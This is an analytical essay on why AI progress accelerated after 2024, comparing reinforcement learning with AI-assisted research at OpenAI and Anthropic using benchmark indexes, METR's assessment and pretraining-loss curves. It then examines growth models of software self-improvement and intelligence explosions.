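AI has improved faster since 2024. Over the same period, reinforcement learning (RL) became a major part of training, and AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors. These two possible causes lead to different forecasts. A new training method speeds up progress only while the method has room to improve, but AI assistance could keep speeding up progress because each better model is a better assistant. There is strong evidence that a new method caused the 2024 speed-up. Both causes are plausible for the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025.

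### How reasoning models learn

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people have written, while RL lets it learn from its own attempts. To train a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code that must pass tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, reasoning step by step, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely.

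In a common version, each of $n$ attempts earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt in proportion to

$$r_i - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ has at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With 16 attempts, this is 1.6% if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries and 81% if it succeeds once in ten. A better pretrained model can therefore learn from many more problems, so the new method still depends on the old one.

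As the first section explained, reasoning models count as a new paradigm by the working test because they can spend more computation on harder questions. RL removed another limit, the need for human examples, since a model can find a solution that nobody has written down and learn from it. It is harder to show that reasoning models meet the other criterion, a lasting change in the rate of improvement for given inputs, because developers were also spending more computing power on RL and on answering questions.

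### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Indexes of this kind give each model an ability $\theta$ and each question or test a difficulty $b$ and a steepness $a$. They then choose the values that best fit the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on one scale. It rates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, instead estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Progress on this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

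Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a straight line could explain the data as well as an accelerating curve. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity, to earlier models and used them to predict later ones, mainly over the following six months. For ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held for four ways of preparing the data, including one designed so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. On any single measure, though, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

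The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and RL works best. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

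The fitted break in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which seems to count against the new method as the cause. But a kinked line with no gap in it will misdate a jump. Suppose scores rise by $s_1$ points a year, jump by $J$ points at time $T$, and then rise by $s_2$ points a year. The two lines meet at

$$T - \frac{J}{s_2 - s_1}.$$

If the trend lines have slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a three-point jump in September would make them meet in April. But part of the early rise was real. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-4 by May 2024.

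The best evidence about the cause became public only in late 2026, when two companies published how well their models predict text. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds with figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Both use pretraining loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Pretraining loss leaves out RL, so comparing it with a model's capability score can show how much later training adds. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of the pairs that Kaplan discusses, with scores from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index.

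| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but wasn't trained as a reasoning model, and it scored 12 points less than o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. So most of the gain in these cases came after pretraining. We can't separate the effect of RL from that of the extra computing power reasoning models use to answer, but both are part of the new method.

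AI assistance is a poor explanation for this speed-up, since the coding agents of 2024 could do little research work. The new method therefore seems to have caused a trend break, but part of the speed-up may be temporary. If a developer raises RL from 1% of training compute to 50%, RL compute grows 50-fold with no increase in the total budget. After that, it can only double once more before further growth requires a larger budget. The LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks RL's share of training compute is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

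### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

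METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. The team could not try the unreleased models but did receive their scores. It dated each model by the day most employees could use it. That date matters because an internal model may help with research for months before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

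The main public evidence is the trend in AECI scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes the newest ones harder to compare.

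METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the speed-up. It attributes much of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI assistance, but its subjective estimate is that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher said AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

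In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Overall progress could still be only twice as fast. An experiment that takes an hour to write instead of a day may still have to wait for computing power, and most ideas fail however quickly people test them.

Readers can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and its redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much.

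Anthropic's own estimate was similar. The public version of its August report said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version put the figure just below two and said it might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

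The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also explains that the scores of later internal models don't fit the view that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, its larger class of model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

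### One speed-up per company?

After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024): the industry-wide speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no break that year, but had one in late 2025 that was also sudden and roughly twofold. Since each company sped up only once, both breaks could have the same cause, large-scale RL, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

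Epoch AI's scores mostly support this description up to the end of 2025. The rates below are simple differences between pairs of models, and most scores are uncertain by several points.

| Company and models | Period | ECI points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 9.7 | 4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 14.0 | 23 |
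| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5.2 | December 2024 to December 2025 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 10.8 | 11 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 16.4 | 13 |

OpenAI's models jumped in capability with its first reasoning models, then kept improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's pace hardly changed over the same period. nostalgebraist's explanation is therefore a serious alternative to AI assistance as the cause of the speed-up, especially since METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered a great deal in late 2025.

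The timing of AI assistance matches the late-2025 break only loosely. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was flat until 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. If AI assistance were the main cause of the break, model improvement should have sped up mainly in 2026. The speed-up should also have come after the rise in merged code, since researchers need time to adapt and new ideas reach a model only at the next training run.

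Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a problem for the idea that Anthropic got the RL gain late. Released in February 2025, it already used extended reasoning and scored 7.5 points more than the version released four months earlier. That gain falls within METR's baseline period, so RL had already raised the old pace, and something had to double it again. Nostalgebraist's explanation can still work if Anthropic used RL only on a small scale at first and expanded it greatly in late 2025. Scores rose by only about two points in the five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits a small first step, but only Anthropic knows how much it spent on RL.

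METR's account also has a problem. If the pace has stayed near double since late 2025, and other causes produced much of the doubling then but AI produces most of it now, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. The pace may instead have risen during 2026, as dprkay believes, and noisy scores may have hidden the change. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the pace afterward was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. The best guess from this exercise is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

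Other causes are possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic had merely caught up with its rivals, and whether Mythos was an unusually large step in training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A large step in compute brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later. At the time, Todd did not think AI assistance explained the jump. METR's report also quotes an Anthropic researcher who favors an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

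The public evidence is inconclusive. It suggests that RL accounted for a large part of the change in late 2025. METR's judgment is a good reason to think that AI assistance has since become important, because the team saw the redacted data, though its members did not all agree.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's figures show that progress in pretraining has also accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

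Before the bend, pretraining had almost stalled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, had similar losses. Over that time OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 152. Most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from post-training and reasoning, and then pretraining started to improve as well.

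AI assistance could have caused the bend, but the commenter gw gives a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then train larger models with computing power it already had. gw thinks an explanation that credits AI would have to account for the bend better than this one does.

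A rough calculation supports gw. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model that produced major results in mathematics. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, compared with 0.08 in the single year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So OpenAI may have caught up on delayed progress without exceeding its earlier pace. The comparison is not conclusive, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

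The bend may also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, and recent models train on more code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into units, and the published curve may not fully correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects such effects shaped the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If the bend is real and gw is right about its cause, progress accelerated sharply without a new paradigm, because OpenAI fixed old problems and applied a backlog of ordinary improvements.

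Anthropic's loss curve goes back to the first Claude of 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models on the curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The two companies measured their losses on different code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

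Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more careful division between pretraining and everything after it. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted the formula

$$\text{ECI} = c_0 + c_1 L + c_2 t,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $t$ the release date. The coefficient $c_2$ gives the yearly improvement among models whose pretraining is equally good. It came to 6.9 points, with an interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the reasoning era improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened at a constant loss.

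The share hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens one of the objections to OpenAI's curve. But the share may not hold for the leading closed models, because open developers can train on the output of stronger closed models, which improves capability without necessarily reducing the base model's loss. Still, the result suggests that developers have gained about as much from refining the new method as from improving the old one.

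### Progress with modest training runs

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. McCandlish disclosed this on X, as 机器之心 reports, and added that many used far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, are around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so these Claude models used at most about five times as much training compute. If training compute had grown 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed in their work on scale-dependent gains, it would have increased 43-fold in three years. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

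The size of the algorithmic contribution is plausible. Anson Ho's best guess, described in the previous section, was that better software of all kinds cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. Over three years that is a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of five from larger training runs, so software would account for about 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The speed-ups since 2024 cast serious doubt on the view that AI progress requires ever larger training runs. Experiments on pretraining at a fixed scale found efficiency gains of only 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, too little to explain the progress between 2023 and 2026. Much of the rest probably came from RL and better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that data had mattered more than model design even within pretraining.

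The weaker claim, that progress requires a lot of computing power, still holds. An innovation whose benefit grows with scale can already be very valuable at $10^{25}$ operations, even if training runs stop growing. The figure for a single run also excludes the experiments that produced the method. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Distillation from a model trained with more compute can also reduce the compute a model needs. In dprkay's analysis, Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models recently improved faster than Mythos, possibly because they were trained on Mythos's output. McCandlish's statement applies to most of the 2026 models, but the largest could be exceptions.

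METR's finding about compute is compatible with all of this, since steady growth in training compute adds to progress without accelerating it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Late-arriving RL and AI assistance would leave different traces in data that the companies already have.

| Measurement | If RL arrived late | If AI assistance is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace over the next year | Stays near the new level or slows | Keeps rising as models improve |
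| Spending on RL | Rises sharply before the late-2025 break | Need not change then |
| Efficiency of pretraining | Unaffected | Improves faster too |
| Pace at OpenAI, which adopted large-scale RL earlier | No second speed-up | A second speed-up once its agents are good enough |

OpenAI's pretraining suddenly improved in early 2026. The resulting bend in its loss curve seems to match AI assistance on the last two rows, but the backlog that gw describes would produce the same bend. Telling the two explanations apart requires the dates of the ideas behind the improvement. If researchers had most of those ideas in 2024 and 2025, before AI could contribute much, then AI assistance did not cause the bend. A list of the main changes to the training method, with the date and origin of each, would help more than another year of benchmark scores.

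A company could measure AI's contribution more directly with an experiment. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using either its newest internal model or one from a year earlier, give both groups the same computing budget, and compare how much they improve training efficiency. The comparison would miss benefits that spread between teams, and a company in a race may not want to slow half of its projects. Records of past experiments would be easier to use. If AI assistance works mainly by letting researchers test more ideas, the number of completed experiments per unit of compute should have risen before the models improved.

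METR saw some of the necessary data, including internal measures of pretraining, RL and the compute used for each. Anthropic redacted the details, so outside researchers have mainly the AECI scores and the two loss curves so far.

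## What growth models say about self-improvement within one paradigm

AI assistance has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but a faster pace is not yet an explosion. If AI doubles the speed of research and it stays there, a decade of progress takes five years. In an explosion, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, without extra people or chips. Economists have expressed this requirement in equations, so we can calculate the conditions that would meet it.

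### The basic loop

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software. When $A$ doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let $R$ be the total research to date, and suppose that

$$A = R^{\,r}.$$

The exponent $r$ measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles $r$ times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so $R$ grows at a rate proportional to $A$.

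To double $A$, researchers have to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if $r$ equals 1, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. When $r$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as Kremer and Roodman found in models of the world economy, but with copies of software in place of people.

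Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take 19 months, and the tenth takes about one month. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take 74 months. That is about the same pace as the threefold yearly gain estimated for pretraining since 2012. So when $r$ is below 1, progress can speed up at first and still be no faster than the old pace in the long run.

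### How much room is left

A paradigm has an upper limit, which the formula leaves out. If today's methods allow only ten more doublings, progress at $r = 1.2$ stops after 19 months. At $r = 0.8$ it stops at the same level, about four and a half years later than at $r = 1.2$. So $r$ determines how quickly AI reaches the limit, but doesn't affect how high the limit is.

| Doublings left in the paradigm | Total gain | Time at $r = 0.8$ | Time at $r = 1$ | Time at $r = 1.2$ |
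|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 11 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 6 years | 30 months | 19 months |
| 20 | 1 million times | 41 years | 5 years | 25 months |

Whether $r$ is above or below 1 hardly matters if only three doublings are left, but with twenty left, it makes the difference between gains that take two years and gains that take four decades. Most of the debate about self-improvement concerns $r$, although the number of doublings left is at least as uncertain.

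In practice, research would probably get harder well before the ceiling. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this by letting the productivity of research fall in proportion to

$$\left(1 - \frac{x}{X}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $x$ is capability and $X$ is the limit of the paradigm. Small gains amplify themselves as long as the help AI gives to later research grows faster than the difficulty. Near $X$ the difficulty rises without bound, so amplification always ends before the limit. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, gains amplify themselves only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit. If the feedback is five times as strong, they do so until about 87% of the way.

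Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the behavior, so they are not forecasts. A breakthrough that moves $X$ outward could also start a new burst of amplification. Successive paradigms might then produce separate accelerations, each of which fades.

Few forecasters have tried to estimate how far software is from its limits, but Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden model both this distance and $r$ in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They guess that once AI can do all AI research, there is a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. So even these two supporters of the idea expect that a software explosion would probably be limited in size.

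### Estimates of $r$

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, $r$ is the ratio of their growth rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) used the number of human researchers to measure effort and concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort has to grow, so $r$ is probably above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarizes a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues as showing that the returns may be high enough, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields.

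These estimates are not fully independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* mentions that it and Eth and Davidson's report both rely heavily on figures Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The value of $r$ also depends on which measure of software progress goes into the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures and assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. The table shows the $r$ that follows from each measure.

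| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale, with compute rising | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, from published models | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All software, including data and later training | 10 times | 2.1 |

The last row is Ho's best guess, from his Epoch AI newsletter. He notes that earlier estimates of $r$ assumed threefold progress, so the higher figure makes an explosion look more likely.

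Estimates of $r$ that span several paradigms may also be too high for a self-improvement loop confined to one. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with 72% of the logarithmic gain in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023. If refinement produced only the other 28% with the same research effort, an $r$ of 1.2 for the whole period would fall to about 0.34 for refinement alone. This is probably too low, because part of the research effort went into finding new architectures, and the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning and most of the gains from better data. But a forecaster who uses the full 1.2 assumes that new paradigms will keep arriving at the old rate.

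Research effort is hard to measure too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If those agents do useful research, effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, and the same rate of progress implies a lower $r$.

### Thorstad's objection

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that good ideas get harder to find in almost every field. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chip research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because good ideas become scarcer no matter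 who is looking for them.

The basic loop already includes diminishing returns. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the number of AI researchers has doubled. In drug research, nothing offset the decline in research productivity because new drugs don't add researchers. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to push $r$ below 1, so evidence that they exist isn't enough to rule one out.

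Thorstad's objection about duration is stronger. He argues against the hypothesis that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That requires returns to stay high through many rounds of improvement, and data from one period can't show that they will. A modest decline in returns per round would add up over twenty rounds. The objection is much weaker against the smaller claim that AI could compress a few years of progress into one.

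He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure playing strength logarithmically, so if a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

### Cunningham and colleagues' calibration

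In the basic loop, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That is a strong assumption, and Cunningham and colleagues replace it with quantities that companies could measure. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without outside help if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%. They rearrange this condition as

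$$r \times \varepsilon_{R} \times \varepsilon_{C} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_C$ measures how much capability rises with software efficiency, and $\varepsilon_R$ measures how much research effort rises with capability. If $\varepsilon_C \varepsilon_R = 1$, the condition is again $r > 1$.

Capability here means the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the historical relation between ECI and training compute that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They take $r$ to be 1, so those 4.5 points have to double the research effort, which means each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

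The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even a correct figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research, which also depends on computing power. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

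This conclusion is sensitive to $r$, because the required gain is about 15% divided by $r$. At $r = 1.9$, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, a gain of 8% would be enough, so a true gain of 9% would exceed the requirement. At the small-scale figure of $r = 0.37$, AI would have to add about 42% per point.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point. In the polls for METR's October 2026 assessment, Anthropic's staff estimated that the speed-up in their own work was about twelvefold. If the rise from fourfold to twelvefold were real and came with fewer than seven ECI points, the gain per point would have passed 15%. But the two surveys may not be comparable, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

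### Growth spurts

Passing the threshold once does not mean that acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show that this would produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose that a system depends on two processes and their computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

AI can improve $A_2$ but not $A_1$. The part that doesn't improve limits the overall gain, as with parallel cores on a chip. If the second process accounts for 90% of the cost at the start, overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold. Measured progress could look explosive until the first process dominated the cost. A spurt ends in the same way when one component, such as a chip kernel, can improve only a little.

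There is some evidence that AI agents run out of easy improvements quickly. In an experiment METR published in July 2026, agents attempted the nanoGPT speedrun. They found gains cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Each further 1% of speed from human contributors cost about \$2,500, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run on a task that people had already optimized heavily, and models have improved since July. But a self-improvement loop within one paradigm would need AI to do exactly this kind of work well.

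A spurt may also have narrow effects. An AI could become very good at shortening training runs, where a program can measure success, without getting much better at work whose quality is hard to check. Training efficiency would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic output.

### The time around the loop

At $r = 1.2$, the doublings in the basic loop shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 27.5 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this result in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI can help with research only after someone has trained and deployed it. Each trip around the loop therefore takes time, which Ord calls the generation time.

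If the $n$th trip takes $T_n$, the total time for infinitely many trips is

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \cdots$$

Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this sum is finite. The sum is finite if each trip takes half as long as the last, but not if the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because those fractions add up without limit even though each trip is shorter than the one before. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much AI improves on each trip.

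A minimum time per trip seems very likely. An AI can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of lithography machines takes decades. Suppose that each trip doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. At $r = 1.2$, the first ten doublings still take 19 months, but the next ten take ten months instead of six. Every later doubling also takes a month, so growth becomes exponential, with efficiency increasing 4,096-fold each year.

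Ord therefore expects progress to start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, and continue as a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum. He expects it to flatten as AI approaches a ceiling. Ord lists the limits of the algorithmic paradigm as one possible ceiling, since even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what other methods could do with the same computing power. In the example above, a paradigm with only ten doublings left would end the acceleration before the generation time reached its minimum.

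This also affects how we should read early data. A rising growth rate doesn't necessarily lead to a singularity, though many people would expect one if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Progress without a singularity could still be too fast to manage. A steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

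### If training compute stops growing

The basic loop holds computing power fixed, because new chips and factories take much longer to build than new software. But the data used to estimate $r$ come from a period when training compute grew enormously, and some innovations help more at larger scales. Forethought estimates in its notes that if compute had been held at $10^{18}$ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every seven.

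In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute, which would halve $r$. He thinks this could very plausibly block a software explosion. Near the threshold, halving $r$ greatly increases the time ten doublings take. If $r$ falls from 1.2 to 0.6, they take 43 years instead of 19 months. If it falls from 1.9 to 0.95, they take three years instead of ten months. Both ends of Ho and Whitfill's range would fall below 1.

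Scale-dependence may also be a reason to expect more from self-improvement. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, progress at $10^{18}$ operations is weak evidence of what researchers could find at $10^{27}$ or $10^{32}$. A loop that began after a large expansion of compute might start with many unexplored ideas, even if compute then stopped growing. Useful algorithms are also easier to recognize at a larger scale. A badly built Transformer would still clearly beat an LSTM in a large training run today, but in a small run a researcher might dismiss its advantage as noise.

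Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that improve small runs, but an AI with a fixed budget would have a strong reason to do so. Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, because if they were, researchers would have found more of them already. He leans against an extreme acceleration, but sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

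I find no data that settle this.

In reality, compute will grow too. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from more capable models pays for more chips. By Cunningham and colleagues' equations, a company could sustain an acceleration through investment alone if its computing budget rose by about 15% with each ECI point and its stock of chips kept pace with its budget. That feedback loop would be slower than one in software because it is limited by the speed of construction.

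### Experiments and human tasks

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A fixed supply of chips only slows the self-improvement loop if thinking can replace experiments, but stalls it otherwise. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the usual measure of how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 if thinking can largely replace experiments and below 1 if research needs both.

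If experiments and labor matter equally at the start and a company multiplies its labor by 100 without adding chips, its research effort grows 30-fold with $\sigma = 2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it less than doubles, however much labor the company adds. In that case, an $r$ above 1 is not enough to make progress accelerate. Progress would accelerate only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

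They tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In a simple model, this means they were replacing labor with compute, and $\sigma$ is 2.58. But experiments may have to be close in size to the largest models to be informative. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly, but companies kept paying for them. In a model that counts large experiments instead of raw compute, $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

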